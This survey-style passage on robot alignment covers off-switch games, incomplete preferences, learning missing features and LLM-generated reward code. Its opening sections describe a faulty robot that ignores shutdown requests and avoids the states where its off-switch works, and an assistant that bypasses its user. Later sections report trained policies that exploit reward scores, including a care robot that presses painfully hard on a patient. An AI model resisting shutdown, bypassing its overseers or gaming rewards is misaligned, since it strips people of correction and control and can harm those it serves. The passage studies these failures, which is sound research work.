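The off-switch result assumes that the robot's belief is a sound summary of its evidence. This assumption may be false when something has gone wrong with the robot, which is when a switch is most useful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the user wants. In one robot out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so that −50 becomes +54. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it believes about the user, so no instruction can change its choice, and it ignores a request to shut down. The expected result over all the robots is a loss whatever the user does. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure.

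If the designer hard-codes the shutdown command, the user can achieve an expected reward of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting down any robot that disobeys. But the faulty robot avoids the states where the switch works if it can, and the loss returns. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a sound robot shuts down instead of working. If it equals the reward the robot expected from continuing, the robot still avoids the switch whenever that brings even a tiny gain.

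A robot with no faults may also bypass its user if it knows something they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that has code to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

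| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to approve only when the computer runs version 2, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs the version 1 code without asking and waits only when it has the version 2 code, the average rises to 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user for the user's benefit. An outside observer might find it hard to tell this from a malfunction. Garber and colleagues also found games in which giving the user more information, or the assistant less, makes the best assistant wait less often. If the assistant knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't, it can always wait without reducing the payoff.

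In the original game, the user's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$, a further limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that could learn the same thing elsewhere might disable the switch, get the information from that other source, and then decide for itself whether to stop. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that a robot's deference depends on where it can get information as well as on how well calibrated it is.

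These results have led some researchers to make stopping a separate requirement. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utilities can guarantee that an assistant accepts correction in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. In the purpose framework, stopping on command becomes a need that the designer builds in. Carey's example supports this approach, since a small, carefully checked piece of code is easier to get right than everything the robot believes about its user. It also shows that the designer must prevent the robot from avoiding the switch.

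### When there may be no single reward to learn

An assistance game assumes that the user has a reward function that can rank every outcome. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this is false, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, some conflicts between them have no correct weighting for a robot to discover, however long it watches.

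A household can face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a user likes how the fruit looks when sorted by colour, but sorting it by type helps a grandparent with poor eyesight find things. The user may be unable to say which matters more, which isn't the same as valuing both equally. Any small advantage, such as a slightly prettier arrangement, would settle a choice between equally valued options, but it leaves the user as torn as before if the two are incomparable.

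*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that reward and utility functions can't represent gaps in a person's preferences, because they give every outcome a number, and any two numbers can be compared. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that when a choice falls in such a gap, behaviour alone can't reveal the person's values, because they have no preference for it to express.

Benavoli and colleagues show how incomparable options affect the off-switch game. A user who has to choose between two such options may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A robot that assumes the user can rank every option will see this as unreliable judgement, which gives it less reason to wait for the user's decision. They propose that the robot allow for incomplete preferences, so it can treat "I can't choose between these" as a meaningful answer.

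Spizzirri replies that keeping several objectives separate only postpones the difficulty, since the robot must eventually do one thing. It can apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask the user every time, and Spizzirri thinks constant asking won't work at scale. But asking may be good enough for a robot that sorts fruit, because conflicts between objectives should be rare and the user can decide each one without settling on a general rule. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision, and objects mainly to its use in autonomous systems that change the world in which people formed their values.

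## Finding out which features of the world matter to the user

Assistance games, like ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, start from a predefined set of possible purposes. If the user's purpose isn't in that set, more evidence won't lead the robot to it and may lead the robot to a different one. This usually happens because a feature is missing. For example, a robot that records only the type of each fruit can't learn that the user cares about colour.

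### A push the robot can't explain

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop and represents only two features, its height above the table and its speed. The user pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, and also presses it down a little. The sideways movement changes neither feature, so the robot registers only the drop in height. If closeness to the table totals 0.2 along the planned path and 0.3 along the path as bent by the push, the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises the weight on that feature by 0.05. The robot then carries the cup lower, still over the laptop, and another push of the same kind lowers it further.

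Keeping a full belief instead of a single estimate doesn't solve this. Suppose the push has a probability of one in a thousand if the user wants the arm low, and one in ten thousand if the user wants it slow. Both explanations are poor, but Bayes' rule weighs them only against each other and makes their probabilities add up to one, so the robot's belief in "low" rises from 0.5 to 0.91.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

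*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) added that check for pushes, and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended it to demonstrations. Designers normally fix $\beta$, the user's reliability in the noisy-rational model, in advance, but in both papers the robot estimates it together with the purpose. If $\beta$ is low for every purpose the robot can represent, the user's behaviour looks random under all of them, and a likely reason is that the robot's model is missing a feature.

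In the pear kitchen, a robot that knows only about type watches its user put the red apple in one bowl and the green apple and green pear in the other. If $\beta$ is 2, somebody sorting by type would produce that arrangement 4.8% of the time, and somebody choosing at random would do so 12.5% of the time. After three such demonstrations, the evidence is about 17 times more likely under random choice than under sorting by type.

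This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing a robot's arm, so for corrections the robot uses a shortcut:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and measures how much each known feature changes.
2. It works out the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have changed those features by the same amount.
3. It compares that push with the one the user made, $u_H$, and estimates

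$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

4. It converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that a known feature explains the push, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
5. It scales its update accordingly:

$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1} = \hat\theta^{\,t} + \alpha\, w\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of components in a push. The factor $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the probability from step 4 and on how much the features changed. When $w$ is 1, this is the original update rule, and when $w$ is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

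Step 3 assumes that people don't waste effort. Suppose the user pushes the arm with 8 units of force sideways and 3 downwards. Pushing straight down with 3 units would have changed the height just as much, so with $k = 3$ the estimate is $3/(2 \times 64)$, or about 0.02. Somebody who wanted the arm lower might push with 3 units downwards and 0.5 sideways, which gives an estimate of 6. If the low estimate leads to a $w$ of 0.1, the weight on closeness to the table rises by 0.005 instead of 0.05.

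The user study had 12 participants correct a seven-joint arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had the feature that participants were trying to correct in half the tasks and lacked it in the other half. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ ended up significantly closer to the desired motion than one with a fixed $\beta$. When the feature was present, the two did equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the robot that estimated $\beta$, but they didn't rate it as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because disregarding a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

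The check can also fail to detect that the robot lacks a feature. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, some demonstrations also happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one of these demonstrations, the robot concluded with high confidence that the user wanted to protect the laptop. The banana kitchen has the same problem, since sorting by colour there looks exactly like sorting by type.

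The method can also give false alarms. When participants had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, although the robot's formula gave the best score for lowering it immediately and keeping it low. A single demonstration therefore looked imprecise even though the robot had the right feature. A low $\beta$ can mean that a feature is missing, that the user is clumsy, or that the robot has a poor model of how people demonstrate, and the method can't distinguish between these causes.

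### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once a robot detects a poor fit, it can ask the user for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes teaching the missing feature with feature traces. The user places the arm where the feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. A full demonstration would be a slower way to teach the feature, because it also reflects everything else the user cares about.

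A neural network learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1 that falls along the trace. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of states, treating the earlier state in each pair as the one where the feature is stronger. A trace of 39 states, about the average length in the experiments, contains 741 such pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of training data. The method also treats all the starting points as equal in value, and all the end points as equal in value, which puts the traces on a common scale. The robot then adds the feature with a weight of zero and uses the push it couldn't explain before to learn how much the feature matters.

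Bobu and colleagues compared learning from feature traces with a neural network that learned the whole reward function from demonstrations. In all three tasks, feature traces gave a reward function closer to the true one, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The reward functions built on their features were still better than those the neural network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But the researchers told participants which features to teach, and most people would struggle to trace something as abstract as comfort. Moving the arm also can't show that colour matters, which is one reason Ngui and colleagues let users edit the scene.

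Users may be unable to name the features they rely on. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, infer these features indirectly by showing people three robot trajectories and asking which two are most alike. The fruit robot could show its user a bowl of red apples, a bowl of red peppers and a bowl of green apples. A user who judges by colour would pair the two red bowls, while one who judges by type would pair the two bowls of apples.

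The network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers and learns from the loss

$$\max\big(d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \delta,\; 0\big)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the pair the user chose, $C$ is the odd one out, $d$ is the squared distance between two lists, and $\delta$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero when $A$ is closer to $B$ than to $C$ by at least that margin. A matching term measures the distances from $B$.

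In a simulated arm task, 100 answers were too few to be useful, but with 1,000 the network beat every alternative. One alternative learned its features from people's preferences between trajectories. It often did worse than a network with random settings, apparently because it picked up details that happened to go with the preferred trajectories. In a study of ten people who gave 100 answers each, the learned features predicted the true ones about twice as well as a random network did. They worked almost as well for a person whose answers the network hadn't seen, so users could share the work of answering. The improvement in predicting preferences was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants also found it hard to judge similarity when two features changed at once.

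Most of this work gives the robot exact positions of objects instead of camera images. *What Matters to You?* (2023) defines the corresponding problem for vision, which is to make a robot's encoder measure the similarity of videos in a way that matches a person's judgment. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) trains visual features from people's preferences.

### Asking a language model what matters

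A person who hears "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" can use background knowledge to work out which feature is missing, without needing ten traces. Language models have much of this knowledge too. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a system called ALGAE. The system gives a language model the user's demonstration and the path the robot would have taken. The model identifies the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to measure it. Inverse reinforcement learning then sets the weights, and the cycle repeats until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration. In simulation, ALGAE measured closeness using the true features. A robot in a home wouldn't have these, so the user would have to judge whether the path was close enough.

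Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, start from the opposite problem, in which the robot measures too much. Their robot arm hands over a coffee mug, and 19 numbers describe the scene, including the positions of the gripper, the table, a laptop and a person. The language model reads the user's instruction and produces a mask $m$, which marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). During training, the method adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises the reward function $r$ if its output changes when it shouldn't:

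$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise added to number $j$. This discourages the reward function from depending on irrelevant numbers without deleting them, so the demonstrations can still override a mistaken mask.

The simulated users liked, disliked or ignored each of five features. A reward function that received the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well as Masked IRL. A version that set the masked numbers to zero needed up to 33% more, and it did badly with the language model's masks because it lost information it needed. On a real arm, with demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the chosen path and the best one was 45% smaller with Masked IRL than with the version without masks. With perfect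 masks, the gap was 59% smaller, so the language model's mistakes noticeably reduced performance.

Many of these mistakes come from vague instructions. If the user says only "Stay away", the system compares the demonstration with the shortest path and prompts a language model to suggest what the user was avoiding. The model's suggestions included the correct interpretation 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction given to the language model | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that it marked |
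|---|---|---|
| Vague ("Stay away") | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified from the demonstration | 71% | 88% |
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 79% | 100% |

With a clear instruction, the model marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Clarifying vague instructions removed many irrelevant numbers, but the model also left out slightly more relevant ones. On preferences it hadn't trained on, Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than the version with neither masks nor clarification. This comparison somewhat favors Masked IRL, because Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

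A robot that stays in one household for years will receive many corrections, and if each one adds a feature, its list of features becomes long and repetitive. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that can also broaden or remove features. After the remark about the laptop, FLEX adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to distance from any electronic device, and removes a feature about a wooden bowl. Demonstrations then determine how much weight each feature gets.

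The first tests used a simulated grid, in which the robot had to avoid things like hot appliances. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best.

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs a feature removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE, which only adds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Start with a long list and only remove | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
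| Language model rewrites the whole list at once | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In sequences of five corrections to a simulated arm, FLEX learned what the user wanted after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly better than ALGAE at understanding their intent, performing the task and avoiding unintended changes. Compared with the method that removes features from a long list, they rated FLEX significantly better only at understanding their intent. The participants watched simulated motion because some of the competing methods made the real arm move erratically.

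FLEX uses language only to decide which features matter. If the user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature, and FLEX ignores what the request implies about that feature's weight.

### The price of a richer set of features

It might seem safest to give the robot every feature anyone could care about. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, explain why this isn't so with a measure of how well a robot's representation $\phi_R$ matches a person's, $\phi_H$:

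$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \big\lVert F^{T}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H)\big\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The observations $o_R$ and $o_H$ are what the robot and the person perceive of the same situation $s$. The matrix $F$ translates the robot's features into the person's, much like the alignment function in the purpose framework, and it has to be linear so that the robot can learn it from little data. The sum measures the translation error. The last term is a penalty, set by $\lambda$, for every dimension in the robot's representation. If a user sorts by colour, a robot that represents only type has a large translation error. A robot that represents colour, type, size and ripeness translates perfectly but is penalised for three dimensions it doesn't need.

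The penalty reflects the extra evidence a richer representation requires. With the five features of Hwang and colleagues, each liked, disliked or ignored, there are $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible preferences. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, so identifying the user's preference takes at least eight correct answers. With ten features, there are 59,048 possible preferences and the minimum rises to 16 answers. Users also care about some features more than others, and learning these differences takes further evidence.

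Adding features also makes it harder for the robot to notice that one is missing. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot with many possible explanations can nearly always find one that fits a single correction. It needs a varied set of corrections to discover that no explanation fits them all.

A language model can reduce the number of answers the robot needs by ruling out features before the user has given any evidence. If it correctly narrows ten features to two, only eight preferences remain, and three answers could be enough. But the robot should treat the model's judgement as a starting belief that the user can overturn. Suppose the model gives "by type" a probability of 99% and "by colour" 1%. With $\beta$ at 2, three placements that fit only "by colour" would raise the robot's belief in it to about 80%. If the model had removed colour from the representation, no number of placements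 could raise that belief.

The FLEX paper acknowledges that language models are most likely to be wrong about unusual or personal preferences. Its arm tests don't show how often this would happen, because they used preferences most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics and lit candles away from tissues. A user with a small espresso and a crowded table might want the cup next to the laptop, and another might sort fruit by which grandchild likes it. The robot would have to learn such preferences from the users themselves.

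## Turning a stated purpose into missions and drives

A robot that can measure colour still has to turn "sort it by colour" into something that governs its behaviour. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues use language models to convert a conversation with the user into missions and then into drives. The result is a short list of labels and formulas that people can read and change. Other systems use language models to write reward functions as code, which has some of the same advantages and several of the same faults.

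### From a request to a list of drives

The work passes through four stages, each with its own language model or its own copy of one.

| Stage | Model | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image description | GPT-4o | A picture, if the user supplies one | A description of the scene and a guess at what the user wants |
| Alignment engine | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | The user's request, the image description and the user's answers | A paragraph that states the purpose in full |
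| Mission generator | Phi-4 | That paragraph | A list of missions, each with a weight |
| Drive generator | GPT-4.1 | The paragraph and the missions | One formula per mission, in Python code |

The alignment engine handles the conversation. Its prompt describes the robot, its surroundings and the range of values each sensor can return. When a user says "Place the apples where they belong", the engine asks for the missing details and rewrites the request, and the user decides when the new version is right. If the robot's sensors or abilities can't support the purpose, the engine is supposed to say so. For example, it should reply that sorting by colour is impossible for a robot that can't measure colour, but it will only do so if the language model detects the mismatch.

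The mission generator breaks the paragraph into end states, such as "red apple on the right side", and weights each by importance. Its prompt also lists the needs the designer has already built in. The drive generator then writes a formula for each mission from the robot's sensor readings. The formula must equal zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission and rise smoothly as the robot gets further from fulfilling it.

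The user confirms the paragraph and never sees the missions or the formulas. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues designed the system this way so that people without technical knowledge could use it, but as a result the user cannot catch a mistake in the last two stages before the robot acts on it.

### The drive behind the questions

The robot starts this conversation because of its built-in alignment need. *Motivational System for the Discovery of Missions in Autonomous Robots* (Cerdas-Vargas, Fallas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in an earlier, text-only version. The need activates an alignment policy, which runs the conversation and then adds the new missions and drives to the robot's memory, where they influence behaviour just as its other drives do.

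Neither version gives a formula for the alignment drive, but it seems to work like a switch that stays on until the user confirms the purpose. The one person who knows the answer therefore decides when the questions stop. However, there is no penalty for each question, and some text-only conversations lasted 11 rounds, by which time a user might say yes just to finish. Neither version can turn the drive back on after a mistaken yes, for example when the user complains about the finished work. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues leave long-term adaptive alignment for future work.

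### The apple example by hand

One test purpose was to arrange apples by colour, with the red apple on the right side of the table and the green one on the left. From a complete description of this purpose, the system produced four missions:

| Mission | Drive | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Robot holds the red apple | $\lvert g-1\rvert + \lvert x_{rob}-x_{red}\rvert + \lvert y_{rob}-y_{red}\rvert$ | 0.2 |
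| Red apple lies on the right | $\max(0,\ 0.5-x_{red})$ | 0.4 |
| Robot holds the green apple | $\lvert g-1\rvert + \lvert x_{rob}-x_{green}\rvert + \lvert y_{rob}-y_{green}\rvert$ | 0.6 |
| Green apple lies on the left | $\max(0,\ x_{green}-0.5)$ | 0.8 |

Here $g$ is 1 when the gripper holds something and 0 when it is empty. The other symbols are positions on the table, with $x$ increasing from left to right. Suppose both coordinates run from 0 to 1.

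If the red apple lies at $x = 0.2$, its placement drive is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. Once the robot has carried it to $x = 0.7$, the subtraction gives $-0.2$, so the drive is zero. The holding drive falls to zero when the robot grasps the apple but returns to 1 when the robot lets go.

Suppose the robot multiplies each drive by its weight and tries to make the total as small as possible. For the red apple alone, the numbers are:

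| Situation | Holding drive | Placement drive | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple at 0.2, empty hand 0.3 away | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Apple in the hand at 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Apple in the hand at 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple released at 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

The total is lowest while the robot holds the apple over the right side of the table, so this robot would never put it down. No choice of positive weights can change that, because letting go raises one drive without lowering the other.

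The weights matter if carrying and releasing are a single action. The robot then compares holding the apple at 0.2, for a total of 0.12, with releasing it at 0.7, for a total of 0.20. Releasing is better only if the placement weight is more than 3.3 times the holding weight, and in the published list it is only twice the holding weight. Even an apple at the far left edge, where the placement drive is 0.5, would produce a tie.

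Romero and colleagues use a different rule, in which the robot pursues the most active goal that its situation allows. They found that only the order of the weights affected behaviour, but they had scaled all their drives to lie between 0 and 1. The apple drives have no common scale. A holding drive can reach 3, while a placement drive can't exceed 0.5, so a mission with a larger weight doesn't always come first. With the hand midway between a red apple at 0.2 and a green one at 0.8, the largest weighted drive is the one for holding the green apple, at 0.78, so the robot would start with the green apple even though the red one comes first in the description. The wrong order does no harm with apples, but a robot stacking cylinders has to start with the largest.

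The weights therefore have to correct for differences in scale as well as rank the missions, and the language model assigns them before anybody has written the drives. A better solution is to count holding the apple only as a step towards placing it. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues, 2025) does this in the same control architecture, e-MDB. Each sub-goal receives activation from the goal it serves and is always less active than that goal, so the robot goes straight to the final goal whenever it can skip a step. Once the apple is in place, the placement goal has no activation to pass on, so the robot has no reason to pick the apple up again.

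This works only if holding has no drive of its own. The user asked for apples in certain places and doesn't care about seeing the robot hold them, so the system could leave out the holding missions. The robot would then learn more slowly, because a holding drive rewards it for a useful first step before it has ever placed an apple.

The published missions also apply to only one table. They name a red apple and a green apple, so a green pear has no drive. The purpose framework requires missions to be independent of the setting, so by its definitions these are closer to goals. For our fruit robot, a true mission would need a drive such as the number of pairs of same-coloured fruit in different bowls plus the number of pairs of differently coloured fruit in the same bowl. This drive is zero exactly when the bowls match the user's purpose, in any kitchen where that is possible.

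### What the experiments found

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the alignment engine on three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. They wrote 15 vague requests for each and ran all 45 under four conditions, with or without an image and with or without answers to the engine's questions. To score each result, they converted it and an ideal description they had written into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then compared the two lists. A score of 1 indicates the same meaning and 0 indicates no relation.

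The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Without answers from a user, images improved the descriptions of all three tasks, but the improvement over text alone was statistically significant only for the apple and sorting tasks. With answers, scores were high for every task, with or without an image. Images then mainly shortened the conversations, from an average of 4.5 rounds to 3.

Conversation was almost certain to help, because the ideal descriptions contained details that nobody could guess. In the sorting task, for example, the red cylinder belonged in the green basket and the blue one in the yellow basket. A high score also doesn't guarantee the right result. Swapping "left" and "right" in the apple description would reverse the arrangement but might barely change a score based on overall similarity. The researchers invented the requests to imitate non-expert users, so the test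 can't show how real users would phrase their wishes or how patiently they would answer.

An expert then judged whether the missions and drives would lead the robot to fulfil each purpose. Missions were valid much more often when a user had answered questions. Even then, the drives for stacking failed in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute these failures to descriptions that were still ambiguous after the conversation.

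In the 2025 version, Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues found that, on average, 89.4% of missions and 84.1% of drives were valid. This time, stacking had the highest share of valid drives of the three tasks, at 94.3%, so it isn't clear which kinds of purpose are hardest. Percentages for single drives can also overstate the system's reliability. If a purpose needs four drives and each has an independent 84% chance of being valid, all four will be valid only about half the time.

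The final test, in 2026, used a real robot whose purpose was to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials, the robot consistently succeeded within three or four steps, close to the minimum, and it needed fewer steps than when only novelty guided it. In an earlier simulation of a similar task, the robot already knew how to pick up the cylinder, put it in the basket and press the button, and it had a success rate of at least 99%.

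These tests show that generated drives can guide a robot through a short task, but not how often a vague request leads to the right behaviour, because the robot never attempted the 45 requests. They also don't show whether the robot would leave the objects alone afterwards, because they measured only the steps needed to reach the arrangement.

### When repeated runs disagree

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that when the purpose was clear, the system produced essentially the same valid drives on every run. When it was ambiguous, repeated runs often gave different drives, some of them invalid. The researchers suggest using such differences as a signal to ask the user more questions, though they haven't built this yet.

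A language model has to fill any gap in the description with a guess, and it may guess differently each time. "Sort the fruit" might produce drives for sorting by colour in one run and by type in the next. "One colour per bowl" leaves much less to guess. The spread of answers is therefore a rough measure of uncertainty, like the entropy of a belief, and it could also supply the number missing from the alignment drive.

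To use this signal, the robot would have to compare the formulas' outputs, since two differently written formulas can be equivalent. It could calculate both sets of drives for many imaginary arrangements and look for one that satisfies the first set but not the second. In the pear kitchen, a green apple beside a green pear would be such an arrangement, and a good one to ask the user about.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence. Even if the user has never said what to sort by, a language model that chooses colour in 90% of runs will choose it in all of five runs 59% of the time, and one that always chooses colour will give the same answer in every run.

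### Language models that write reward code

Reward functions are hard to write by hand. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were less than ideal. Ma and colleagues treat the task as a search:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\; F\big(A(R)\big)$$

Here $R$ is a candidate reward function, $A(R)$ is the policy the robot learns from it, and $F$ measures how well that policy does the task. For the fruit robot, $F$ could count the pieces in the correct bowl. $R$ could also give partial credit for approaching a piece, grasping it and carrying it, which makes learning faster.

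Eureka gives a language model the task description and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The model writes 16 reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each. It then keeps the reward function whose policy has the highest overall score $F$ and reports to the model how each part of that reward changed during training. The model uses this report to write 16 new versions, and the process runs for five rounds in all. With GPT-4, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Replacing the detailed report with $F$ alone lowered performance by 28.6% on one group of tasks.

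Eureka finds a good way to teach a task, but someone who already knows what counts as success has to supply $F$. If $F$ counts fruit sorted by type, Eureka will train the robot to sort by type very well, even if the user has a different purpose.

Ma and colleagues therefore also tried Eureka without $F$. A person watched a simulated humanoid learn to run, and their written comments replaced the automatic report. When 20 other people compared videos, a large majority preferred this runner to one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. It was slightly slower, but its gait was steadier and safer. The original score measured speed and did not capture something people cared about.

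*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes 14 methods of this general kind. Language to Rewards, from 2023, uses one prompt to describe the desired motion and another to set the weights of ready-made reward terms. Text2Reward writes free-form reward code and revises it when a person comments on videos of the result. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey, reports that Text2Reward matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of 17 tasks. Among the newer methods, REvolve evolves a population of reward functions, CARD screens each new reward function before training, and RDA replaces $F$ with the judgement of a vision-language model.

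| System | What decides whether a reward is good | How a user can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards (2023) | The person watching the robot | Typed corrections, with no retraining |
| Text2Reward (2024) | The person watching videos | Written comments, followed by retraining |
| Eureka (2023) | A task score | Written comments in place of the automatic report |
| REvolve (2025) | People's choices between pairs of videos | Those choices, plus written criticism |
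| CARD (2025) | Whether it scores stored successes above stored failures | No direct route |
| RDA (2026) | A vision-language model that rates each subtask | A clearer instruction |
| Language-to-drives system (2026) | The user's approval of a paragraph | Answers given before the robot acts |

The reward-writing systems test an objective by letting a robot learn from it, whereas the language-to-drives system accepts a drive without this test. The testing requires far more computation. A standard search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trains 40 policies, usually for a million simulated steps each, so a household robot could hardly repeat the search for every request.

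The basic loop has changed little since Eureka. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses it as a baseline, running it with GPT-6 Astra for two rounds of two candidates each. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods using Claude Opus 5. REvolve did best overall, with an automatic score replacing its human judges. Only four of 30 design choices clearly helped, and these were simple, such as summarising the feedback.

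### How often the code rewards the wrong thing

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two requirements for reward code, that it runs and that it reflects what the user meant. Only the first is easy to check automatically. One version of the method in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also checked that each reward function scored an expert's movements higher than random ones. This check rejected none of about 600 candidates, so current models seldom make mistakes that crude.

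Subtler mistakes are common enough to matter. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a language model that wrote a reward for walking using the right three quantities: forward speed, upright posture and height. But its formula penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, though the task allowed both. Overall, it rewarded the robot for not walking. The researchers deliberately left this reward unrevised, and a round of training would probably have exposed the problem.

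A robot can score well in training and still behave badly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched clips of policies trained on generated rewards. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the researchers judged all 9 unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

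The problem came partly from the language model and partly from the benchmark's hand-written walking reward. The researchers wrote two simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much of that reward as the learned policies did. A search that uses such a score to choose between rewards will favour those that lead policies to exploit the score.

When a vision-language model replaced the score, it was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies, but its error on good ones was almost twice theirs. It is therefore least reliable near the end of a search, when it has to distinguish a good policy from a very good one. Video also doesn't show some failures, such as a robot pressing with the wrong force.

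These results don't give an overall error rate for generated objectives. The human ratings come from two people who knew the tasks well, and the tasks are simulated benchmarks with prewritten instructions. A user's half-formed request would add the ambiguity that Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tried to remove.

### What people gain from an objective they can read

When people can read a robot's objective, they can find mistakes in it before the robot acts on them. Anyone who works through the apple drives can see that the robot gains nothing by letting go. They may also notice that $g$ doesn't record which object is in the gripper, so the drive for holding the green apple falls to zero if the robot holds the red apple directly above the green one.

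People can also correct the objective without collecting new examples. To keep the red apple further to the right, an engineer changes 0.5 to 0.6. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), which sets out the purpose framework, gives the example of a user who wants a robot to visit someone during the day. When the incentive is too weak, the user leaves that mission unchanged and adds a second one, not to visit at night, with a penalty of −10.

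Such an edit can take effect at once in a system that recalculates its drives as it works. With most reward code, it has no effect until the robot is retrained, because a neural network controls the robot, as *Weights or Skills?* points out. The code therefore shows what the network was trained on, which is an imperfect guide to what it will do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no relation between how closely a generated reward resembled the benchmark's own reward and how well the resulting policy performed.

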